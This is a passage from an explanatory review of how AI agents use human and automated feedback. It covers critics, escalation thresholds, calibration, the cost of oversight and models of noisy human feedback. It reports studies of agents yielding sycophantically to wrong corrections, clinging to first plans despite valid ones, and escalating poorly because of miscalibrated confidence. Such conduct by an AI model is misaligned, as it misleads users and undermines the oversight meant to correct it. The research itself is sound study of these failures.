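| 90% | 28 | 54 | −2.6 points |
| 95% | 14 | 57 | −4.3 points |

The critic is equally skilled in every row. As the agent improves, the critic has fewer failures to correct and more successes to ruin. If s is the agent's success rate without the critic, adding the critic changes that rate by 0.28 − 0.34s, so the critic lowers it once s exceeds about 82%. Users' edits to plans that were already perfect are the extreme case, because they could only make the plans worse.

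In practice, a better agent's remaining errors may be harder to notice, so the critic would rescue a smaller share of failing runs. A better agent might also resist wrong corrections more often and so lose fewer good runs, but it would be unwise to count on that. Robinson and colleagues found no reliable link between how well an agent did alone and how well it did under malicious advice.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured recovery and disruption with an automated critic. They trained a small language model to predict whether a run would fail. It rated an example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

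The table shows success rates in per cent without the critic and with the best of the four versions the researchers tried. HotPotQA consists of questions that require several facts, GAIA of research tasks, and ALFWorld of simulated household chores.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
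| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

The critic helped only on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed, and the gain was statistically reliable only for Qwen. In a trial of 50 of these tasks, the critic turned about 12% of Qwen's failing runs into successes and made about 56% of its successful runs fail, though the 56% appears to rest on only 16 runs. The critic still raised overall success, because 89% of the runs would have failed without it. But frequent failure doesn't guarantee a benefit, since Qwen failed about four times in five on GAIA and the critic made its results worse there.

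On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. An early objection often made the agent drop that answer and start an unnecessary search, which led to further objections. Even a critic that predicted failure perfectly and intervened only in runs bound to fail would have added just 4 to 8 points.

A human critic can say what is wrong rather than just give a vague warning, and one who knows the answer may rescue far more runs than this critic did. But a longer explanation isn't necessarily better. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success on HotPotQA rose from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% it reached without a critic. MiniMax's success fell from 37% to 25%. Nobody seems to have measured the same two rates for live human feedback.

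Recovery and disruption rates are hard to measure because agents vary from run to run. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would "recover" half its failures and "disrupt" half its successes if someone ran it twice without feedback. These chance changes cancel out on average in the overall success rate, but they make both rates look higher than they are.

### Clinging to the first plan

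Agents can also fail by ignoring a valid correction. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose first plan headed in the wrong direction, for example towards recommending an unsuitable investment. The agents then received three rounds of feedback that could correct them. The first round reversed the wrong direction in 46% of cases, the second in 13% of those that remained, and the third in 7% of those still left. About 44% were therefore still wrong after all three rounds.

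Some decline would be expected because the easiest cases drop out first, so the researchers intervened in individual rounds to check whether that explained all of it. Forcing the wrong direction to survive the first round raised the share of runs that ended wrongly by 30 percentage points. Doing the same in the second and third rounds raised it by only 9 and 4 points, so the first round did matter most.

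The history seems to be part of the reason. With the full history, 43.5% of runs ended with the wrong decision, compared with 30.7% when the agents saw only the task and the most recent round. An agent that rereads its own earlier reasoning finds support there for what it has already decided, so one new objection is less likely to change its decision.

These results don't show how agents respond to a person who corrects an honest planning mistake. The wrong directions were deliberately planted in outside material, and the feedback came from tools and models. But human users have seen similar behaviour, including the developer whose coding agent stayed on the wrong track even after receiving the right information.

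The same agent can accept a mistaken correction and later resist a valid one. If the Lisbon passenger remembers the right date in round 4, the agent may keep following her first, mistaken correction. Making an agent less yielding doesn't solve the problem, because it may then reject valid corrections too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests models with two kinds of objection. In one, the user only insists that the answer is wrong, and in the other, the user gives evidence for the correct answer. Training a model to resist the first kind can also make it worse at accepting the second.

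When the passenger gives a date, the agent can sensibly ask for evidence, since the invitation can show whether she is right. Asking her to prove that she would prefer a later flight makes no sense, because only she knows what she prefers.

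## What does a human critic cost, and when should an agent ask?

When the agent asks the passenger which flight she would prefer, she has to stop what she is doing, read enough of the plan to understand the question, and make up her mind. The agent may have to wait for her answer. If the agent asked about every step, she could book the flight faster herself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar complaint from a Reddit user, who found that watching over an agent took several times longer than doing the work. That is one anecdote, and measurements of the time and effort involved are harder to find.

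### What the cost consists of

Most of the figures here come from He and colleagues' planning study and from a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The cost has six parts:

- Reading time is the time it takes to understand a question or check a result. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, people took around four minutes to reject a wrong answer correctly.
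- Waiting time is the delay before the person replies. When Alibaba's customer service workers took over a chat from an agent, they took an average of 19 to 21 seconds to answer each message.
- Interruption is the effort of leaving one task for another and finding one's place again. Alibaba's workers handled about three chats at once and spent 46% of an average chat's length away from it. That shows how divided their attention was, but not what each switch cost them.
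- Mental workload is how demanding the work feels. It rose in He and colleagues' study when people took part in planning or execution.
- Pay is what someone spends on the person's time. He and colleagues paid £8.10 an hour, and a clinician or programmer costs far more.
- Delay to other tasks is the time that other work stands still while the person deals with the agent.

Some of these overlap. Pay already covers reading time, for example, so adding the two together would count the same minutes twice.

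He et al. measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate six aspects of how a task felt. Taking part in planning affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Reviewing actions affected effort and people's sense of how well they had done. Both kinds of involvement went with a heavier load. People who worked on a stage were also less confident about it than people who left it to the agent.

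Participants who both edited plans and reviewed actions took longer than the rest, so the researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes, or £1.35, on top of the expected half hour. Their success rate was only two percentage points higher than the agent's alone. Over six tasks, that is a gain of about 0.12 successes, so each additional success took about 83 minutes of extra work and £11 in pay. These figures are very rough, because the two-point gain could easily be due to chance and some of the extra time may have been spent learning the controls.

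The same effort helped much more on the trip to Japan, where success rose by 16 points. If people spread the ten minutes evenly over the six tasks, each additional success there took only about ten minutes. An agent that asked for help with the trip and booked the return flight by itself would have made better use of people's time, but it would have had to predict which task it was likely to get wrong.

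### A field experiment in customer service

Alibaba ran its experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace, with 647 customer service workers and about 681,000 chats. It gave 302 randomly chosen workers an agent that could handle standard problems by itself. These workers supervised the agent's chats and handled the rest of their chats themselves, while the other 345 had no agent. Only 5.8% of chats were simple enough for the agent.

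Workers could take over from the agent at any time. A monitoring algorithm also handed chats to them when a request was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared each group of chats with similar ones that workers without an agent had handled from start to finish.

| What triggered the handover | Chats | Length, as published | Length, converted | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
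|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm: frustration | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker's own decision | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The published percentages are differences between logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages only when small. The converted column gives the ordinary percentages.

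Technical escalations added time, but customers were about as satisfied afterward as those who had dealt only with a person, and no more likely to come back with the same problem. Emotional escalations added the most time and had worse results on both measures. Workers also put less effort into them. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other two groups, and did less to find out what was wrong or to offer solutions.

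Wang, Zhu and colleagues think the timing explains this. Emotional escalations came late in the chat, when the customer was already angry and the worker may have seen little hope of putting things right. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, and the damage was smaller. Pay may also have played a part, because workers could earn a quality bonus on chats they handled themselves but apparently not on chats that were eligible for the agent. That gave them little financial reason to persist with an angry customer. Pay can't be the whole explanation, though, since the same pay applied to technical escalations.

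The figures for each kind of handover are less certain than results from a randomised experiment would be, because Alibaba randomised workers, not handovers. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, but they couldn't tell which customers in the comparison group would have become frustrated with an agent. Some customers are hard to please whoever serves them, so the agent and the late handover probably caused less than the full 0.93-point drop. Only about 17% of customers in the whole study left a rating. The extra chat length includes the agent's part, so it isn't all extra work for the worker.

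The comparison of all chats eligible for the agent is better supported because it relies on random assignment. These chats became about 15% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points. The main analysis found no clear change in how many customers came back, but an hour-by-hour version found an increase.

When workers also supervised the agent, their other chats became 1.8% shorter and the ratings of those chats rose by 0.09 points. Workers switched away from them less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. An agent can therefore reduce the delay to other tasks if it takes away more work than it creates. This agent handled only a small share of the chats, so the result may not hold for workers who spend most of their day supervising.

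### When a question is worth its cost

DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for when an agent should hand a decision to a person. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, c the cost of the person's labour and w the cost of an error. (Here w is a sum of money, not the person's wish as in the planning loop.) Then:

- expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × w
- cost of asking = c

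Asking is cheaper when c < (1 − p) × w, which rearranges to:

ask when p < 1 − c/w

Suppose a wrong booking costs the passenger £50 to fix and a question takes £5 worth of her time. Then c/w is 0.1, and the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If fixing it cost £500, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure.

This version assumes that the person is always right. If she is right only with probability q, asking her costs her time and still leaves a chance of error:

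- expected cost of asking = c + (1 − q) × w

Asking is now cheaper when c + (1 − q) × w < (1 − p) × w, so the rule becomes:

ask when p < q − c/w

With c/w at 0.1, the threshold for asking falls from 0.90 for a perfect critic to 0.75 for one who is right 85% of the time. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting a booking right, and a wrong booking costs £50. Acting alone costs £10 on average, asking a perfect critic costs £5, and asking the 85% critic costs £5 + 0.15 × £50 = £12.50. An agent that assumed the 85% critic was perfect would ask her and lose an average of £2.50 compared with acting alone. Even if her time were free, the agent shouldn't replace its own answer with hers when it is 90% sure and she is right only 85% of the time.

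The value of q depends on the question. DiSorbo and Ju treat the person's answer as the truth, which suits questions about their preferences but not questions about facts they could get wrong. If the costs are the same, an agent should therefore ask more readily about preferences than about facts.

The value of q also changes during a task. Under the rule, an agent asks when it is least sure, but those cases may also be hard for the person, which would lower q. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests that frequent questions may lower q further. If an agent asks about everything, q could fall so low that asking is no longer worthwhile.

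The same reasoning applies when an agent hands its work to a stronger model instead of a person. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small model that can pass a task to a larger one partway through. If the larger model is right with probability q, the threshold at the end of the task is again q minus the ratio of the cost of handing over to the cost of an error. Earlier on, handing over also saves the small model's remaining work, which raises the threshold slightly. But the small model may get a clearer idea of whether it will succeed by continuing for a while, which is a reason to wait.

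### Whether agents know when to ask

To use either rule, an agent needs calibrated confidence, meaning that when it gives itself a 90% chance, it is right about 90% of the time. If it overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points and the threshold is 0.90, it will ask only when its real chance is below 0.80. It will then act on a booking with a real chance of 0.82, at an expected cost of £9, when asking a perfect critic would have cost £5. An agent that underestimates its chances will ask questions that aren't worth the person's time.

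DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight language models followed the rule. They used decisions people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, and whether readers considered a comment toxic. Each model predicted the decision, then either acted on its prediction or escalated. Most prompts included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan 91% of the time. The hints let the researchers see how the models behaved at different levels of accuracy without relying on the models' own estimates.

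All eight models escalated less as the hint became more accurate, but they differed greatly in how accurate it had to be. The table shows the accuracy at which each model escalated about half the time, estimated from a straight line through its results. The last column follows from the rule 1 − c/w.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time | Cost of an error for which this is the right threshold |
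|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times the cost of asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The prompts didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that asked far less often, even if the company hadn't decided that errors mattered less. For the last two models, the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so no ratio of costs would justify their behaviour.

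The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, saw how often each model escalated, and worked out what accuracy would have produced the same rate with a hint. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% estimated and 78% actual accuracy, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These estimates are indirect, so if a model escalated less without a hint for some reason other than confidence, the method would still count that as overconfidence.

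The models chose better between acting and escalating when researchers told them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, especially when they could also reason at length. At that ratio, a model should act only if its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62% of the time without this information, 64% with it, and 79% when it also had room to reason. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 65%, 76% and 87%.

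Training Qwen3.5-9B worked even better. After learning from worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost, it followed the rule almost perfectly, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, however, it made up an accuracy and was right only about 84% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own accuracy, and a real agent seldom gets a hint that states it.

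Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. He shows that the extra loss from imperfect decisions depends on how badly calibrated the agent's confidence is, and argues that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule. The hardest cases are when the agent is confident and wrong, because its confidence gives it no reason to ask. His test with real models used one pair of small coding models and confirmed two of his three predictions.

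### How much review a target requires

A constant error in confidence is fairly easy to correct. If an agent always overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points, its developers can add 10 points to the threshold below which it asks a person. They can't correct confidence that is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because no threshold will send a person the cases that need one.

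Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *READY or Not*, which tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The researchers then worked out what would happen if a clinician reviewed every case below a chosen level of confidence:

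overall accuracy = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify for a 76% target, an agent and its reviewers had to reach it with a statistical margin for chance, so the researchers aimed for 81% when setting the threshold.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same target, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. That is 96 more reviews per 1,000 questions. If each review took ten minutes, choosing Sonnet 5 would save 16 hours of a clinician's time.

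By a rough calculation, clinicians reviewing cases at random would have to check nearly half of them to reach 81% accuracy with either agent. Using the agents' stated confidence to choose the cases reduced that share by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

No clinician reviewed cases in this study, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and the amount of review needed depends on that assumption. That figure may be too high, because reviewers see the cases the agent found difficult. It also limits accuracy to 90%, even if reviewers check every case. A hospital that wanted 95% would need better reviewers, even if its agent chose well which cases to send them.

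### Several agents, one person

So far, c has been the cost of a single question. When several agents share one person, each question also makes the other agents wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this with a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can either search old records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. Either way, it can also send the manager a question. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

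The model includes four costs: delay to each task, searching, interrupting the manager with a question, and the manager's time to answer it. Searching doesn't involve the manager, but each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, which falls to about 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

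An agent therefore can't decide when to ask based on its own uncertainty alone. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the manager can reply while the agent does that work. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

A question's priority also depends on which other questions are waiting. Suppose the manager answers one question an hour. Agent A can do nothing until it gets its answer, and each hour of delay costs £1. Agents B and C each have two hours of other work to do first, but any delay after that costs £3 an hour.

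| Questions waiting | Order of answers | Cost of avoidable delay |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | £0 |
| | B, A | £1 |
| A, B and C | A, B, C | £3 |
| | B, C, A | £2 |

If A is waiting with only B or only C, the manager should answer A first, because B and C can each work for two hours without an answer. If all three are waiting, A should come last, because answering it first would push either B or C into the third hour, which is worse than making A wait for two. A's task is the same in both cases, so an agent that looked only at its own task could not know how urgent its question was.

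Finding the best schedule takes too long when there are many tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang approximate it by calculating how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and combining the results. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible schedule. It cost 18% to 31% less than three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with real language-model agents doing purchasing tasks.

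The savings depend on the simplifying assumptions that the scheduler has the true probability of each search succeeding and that the manager always answers correctly. A real manager with a queue of questions may start to answer carelessly, and a wrong answer to one agent can create more work than the schedule saved.

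## How can an agent plan with feedback it cannot fully trust?

In the basic planning loop, the agent takes every comment at face value. It could instead treat each comment as evidence of what the person wants and weigh it against everything else in the history. To do that, it needs a model of how people form their comments, including how often those comments are wrong.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

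The standard model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret many kinds of feedback to robots. Let u(x) be how well option x serves the person's goal. The chance that the person picks x is:

P(x) = exp(β × u(x)) / sum over all options y of exp(β × u(y))

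β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always picking the best option. With two options, the chance of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × Δ)), where Δ is the difference in value. If one flight is better by 1 unit, a passenger picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. If it is better by only half a unit, those chances fall to 62% and 82%. Under this model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, which is also when mistakes matter less.

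The agent uses the formula in reverse to infer the goal from the choice. Suppose a passenger picks an expensive 10:40 flight over a cheap one at 6 a.m. Before she chose, the agent thought she was equally likely to care more about sleep or about money. Under either goal, the matching flight would be better by 1 unit. After her choice, the agent should be 73% sure that she cares more about sleep if β is 1, and 95% sure if β is 3.

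Jeon and colleagues extend this to feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Switching a robot off is a choice not to let it continue, and correcting it is a choice of one correction over the others the person could have made. The agent has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can mislead it. If a passenger approves a 6 a.m. flight because it was the only one on the screen, an agent that assumes she compared every departure will conclude that she likes early starts.

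### When the agent misjudges the person

Suppose the agent assumes β is 3, but the passenger's real β is 1. After she picks the later flight, the agent calculates a 5% risk of having misread her, when the risk is really 27%. The opposite mistake is milder, because an agent that underestimates β will wait for more evidence before settling on a goal.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) also found, using simulations, that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, so they advise erring on the low side. Simulated people guided an agent through a grid of coloured squares, and the agent either assumed that β was 1 or estimated it from practice rounds in which it knew the person's goal. Estimating β helped most when people made many mistakes.

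In a further test with seven real people, estimating β helped when they had to demonstrate a route with slippery controls. It made little difference when they only had to choose between two routes, because they nearly always chose well. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that an agent can get more dependable feedback by asking for it in an easier form.

Practice rounds are hard to arrange during a real task, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the agent can't determine β without them. In the formula, only the product of β and u affects the prediction, so a careless passenger with strong preferences can behave exactly like a careful one with weak preferences. The agent can check a passenger's dates against her invitations to see how often she gets them right, but it has no similar record of her tastes.

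A single β also describes random scatter better than a bias in one direction. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who thought only of the short term, estimating β helped the agent infer their goals more accurately, though an agent that knew about the bias did better still. When the simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen, estimating β didn't help.

One response is to give each judgement its own β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this when training a language model on people's preferences. A second model estimates the probability D that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as sticking with a bad investment because of the money already spent. The weight of that choice is then:

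β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. D depends on the answer the person chose as well as on the question, so someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with a known best answer, and by default marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted weights chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained without them. The method suits in-loop feedback in one respect, because it can assess a single judgement from a single person. But a passenger who keeps an expensive hotel booking may do so because she has already paid for it or because she likes the hotel.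 If the second model wrongly rates her choice as likely biased, the agent will discount a real preference.

### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

More data doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. A passenger who turns down every 6 a.m. flight may hate early starts and choose accordingly, or she may love them and always choose the opposite of what she wants. In the choice formula, reversing the signs of both β and u leaves every prediction unchanged.

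The second explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to rule out wrong ones. Some wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one and would lead the agent to serve the person very badly. In a less absurd case, a passenger who always buys non-refundable tickets may enjoy the savings or may underestimate how often her plans change, and watching her buy more tickets won't reveal which.

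The agent therefore needs an assumption about which behaviour shows what the person really wants, and it can't learn that assumption from behaviour. It might assume that what she says after rereading the invitation reflects her wishes better than what she said before. That assumption gives the agent a reason to show her the invitation and ask again.

### Counting praise and criticism

An agent can also skip the person's goal and ask only whether an action was right. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a way to do this for agents that learn by trial and error. A person labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C, which the researchers call consistency. If an action has d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then:

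P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

When d = 2 and C is 0.8, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If C is 0.55, the probability is only about 0.60, and the agent would need a surplus of 14 "right" labels to reach 0.94.

The agent then multiplies this probability by its own estimate from experience and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the first has a 94% chance of being right based on the labels but only 30% based on the agent's experience. The combined estimate is about 87%. The person's labels have a lot of influence, but strong evidence from the agent's experience can still outweigh them.

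The formula uses only the surplus of "right" labels over "wrong" ones. An action with two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones gets the same 94% as an action with ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones. With C at 0.8, such an even split would be very unlikely if all the labels came from people who agreed about what was right. We would expect it from two groups with different tastes, but the formula can't represent that possibility. It assumes that the person knows the right action and that errors arise only between what the person means and what the agent receives.

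Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. With perfect labels, it clearly beat three other ways of using feedback. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, it was the best method in *Frogger* but not in *Pac-Man*. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that researchers confirmed in 2015 that the method also worked with human trainers.

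In the same games, setting C too low made the agent ignore useful labels, while setting it too high sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues therefore recommend a slight overestimate, but warn that too high a value can leave the agent with a poor strategy when feedback is rare. Their recommendation seems to contradict the advice from Ghosal and colleagues. The difference probably comes from what else the agent can learn from. The game-playing agent got hundreds of attempts and a score after each one, so it could recover from a bad label. A travel agent that buys one ticket gets only one attempt, so a low estimate is safer in that case.

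### Praise for getting better

A person may call an action right at first and wrong later because the agent has improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. For the first two rounds, the dog took either a bad route through the green squares, an acceptable detour, or the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and people scored each step from −50 to 50.

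| Dog's route in the first two rounds | Average score for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Through the green squares | +9.8 |
| The detour | −18.3 |
| The best route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the same detour when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't, so the feedback would appear contradictory if an agent only averaged the scores.

COACH, the learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this result, treats a score as a comparison with what the agent usually does:

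advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of the agent's current behaviour

Suppose a dog can take a bad route worth 0, a detour worth 6 or the best route worth 10. The detour's advantage, which is its value relative to what the dog usually does, is +6 if the dog usually takes the bad route and −4 if it usually takes the best one. The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. As it improves, the trainer can give less praise without undoing what it has learned.

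An older system, TAMER, learned to predict the score a person would give each action and chose the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this could fail on a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then once more, mildly, for the same behaviour. The mild reward lowered the predicted score for staying still, and the robot drove off. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although one of the researchers trained it.

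The advantage formula doesn't fully match the feedback people gave. A dog that had always taken the detour was no better or worse than before, so its score should have been around zero, but people gave it −18.3. COACH also has no way to represent a mistaken trainer. If someone praises a step in error, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it, just as it would if the praise reflected a real preference.

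Most planning agents no longer use these methods. Developers usually train language models on comparisons between whole answers, using the noisy choice formula, and an agent that receives a comment during a task reads it as text. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, explains that written comments are attractive because they can describe what is wrong and how to fix it, which a score can't. But an agent that reads comments as text has no explicit C or β to set how far it should trust them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the older work with a lesson that still applies, namely that a person's feedback isn't the same as the score an agent should maximise. For example, a passenger who writes "much better" about a second draft may still reject a third that is no better than the second.

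### Combining several raters

When several people judge the same cases, their disagreements give some idea of who is reliable. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating this without knowing any of the right answers:

1. Give each case a provisional answer, such as the majority verdict.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each verdict when the provisional answer is "approve" and when it is "reject". This separates a lenient rater from a careless one.
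3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the better raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results settle.

Suppose three reviewers judge plans independently, and good and bad plans are equally common. One reviewer is right 80% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. If the first rejects a plan and the other two approve it, the odds that the plan is good are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.2/0.8), or about 0.56 to 1. That is a probability of 36%, so the more accurate reviewer's rejection outweighs the two approvals.

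*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to training data for language models. In one dataset, 227 people had made 10,461 comparisons between answers. The researchers estimated each person's reliability, worked out which answer was probably better, and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agreed. With a standard training method, Llama-3-8B's win rate on a set of difficult requests was 43.7% without these adjustments and 46.6% with them, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The lowest reliability scores went mainly to people who had labelled very little, so they reflect missing data more than poor judgement.

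The method assumes that each comparison has one hidden true preference. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean an objectively correct answer, but the assumption still affects what the model learns. Their method labeled 29% of the comparisons as ties, up from 12% under a simple vote, and left them out of training. Some of these ties presumably came from careless votes. In others, people may have wanted different things, and then the model learned from neither side.

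Three problems make the approach a poor fit for feedback during a task. First, there is often only one rater. If a passenger judges every step alone, her verdicts are also the provisional answers, so her measured agreement with them will always be perfect.

Even with several reviewers, their errors are often correlated. If two reviewers approve any plan that reads well, they will outvote a careful colleague, and the method will then mark the careful colleague down. Correlation also limits how much averaging can help. If the errors of n judges have a variance of s² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

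s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The 25 judges in the earlier example had independent errors with s = 2, so their average had a variance of 0.16. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1.31, and adding more judges could not bring it below 1.2.

The third problem is that people with unusual tastes can get low reliability scores. Suppose Dev, Ella and a colleague with Dev's tastes all judge the same hotel bookings. Ella will usually be outvoted, so she will get a low score even if she makes no mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimated C separately for eight simulated trainers who were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and the agent learned better than with a fixed C of 0.8. A trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the agent can do the opposite of what they say. But if Ella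 only seems wrong because her tastes are unusual, the agent will learn to do the opposite of what she wants.

Estimating reliability could still help a company whose staff often review the same plans against a written policy, because those reviews have a right answer that shouldn't depend on the reviewers' tastes.

### Asking for better feedback

An agent with only one critic can't average out her mistakes, but it can make them less likely or easier to spot. The table uses the earlier example of the passenger who wrongly believes her Lisbon workshop is on Friday.

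| Technique | Example | Can it tell a preference from an error? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a specific question | "Which day is the workshop?" instead of "Is this plan all right?" | Yes, if the question covers only a fact or only a wish | The agent asks about the wrong detail |
| State assumptions | "This plan assumes you want to arrive the evening before" | Only if she responds | She skims it, and the agent takes silence for consent |
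| Offer alternatives | Wednesday evening for £140 or Thursday morning for £95 | Not by itself, since she may choose on the basis of the wrong date | The option she wants is missing |
| Request a reason | "Why do you prefer Thursday?" | Often, because the agent can check facts in her answer | She gives a plausible reason that isn't the real one |
| Confirm a correction that conflicts with evidence | "The invitation says Thursday. Has the date changed?" | Yes, for facts | The agent's evidence is out of date |
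| Keep steps reversible | Buy a refundable ticket | No, but it limits the damage from either | Refundable options cost more or run out |

Offering alternatives has a firmer basis in the choice model than the other techniques, because the agent knows exactly which options the person compared. Ghosal and colleagues also found that when a person makes many errors, the agent learns more from her choices between two options than from her demonstrations. The agent may mistake the better of two poor options for what she wanted, so it should let her answer "neither".

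A reason is useful because it can help an agent separate what a person believes from what they want. The passenger wrote that the workshop is on Friday, so she wants to fly on Thursday. Her message contains a belief about the date and a wish to arrive the day before. The invitation contradicts only the belief, so the agent can question the date and still respect her wish, which would mean a Wednesday flight if the invitation is right.

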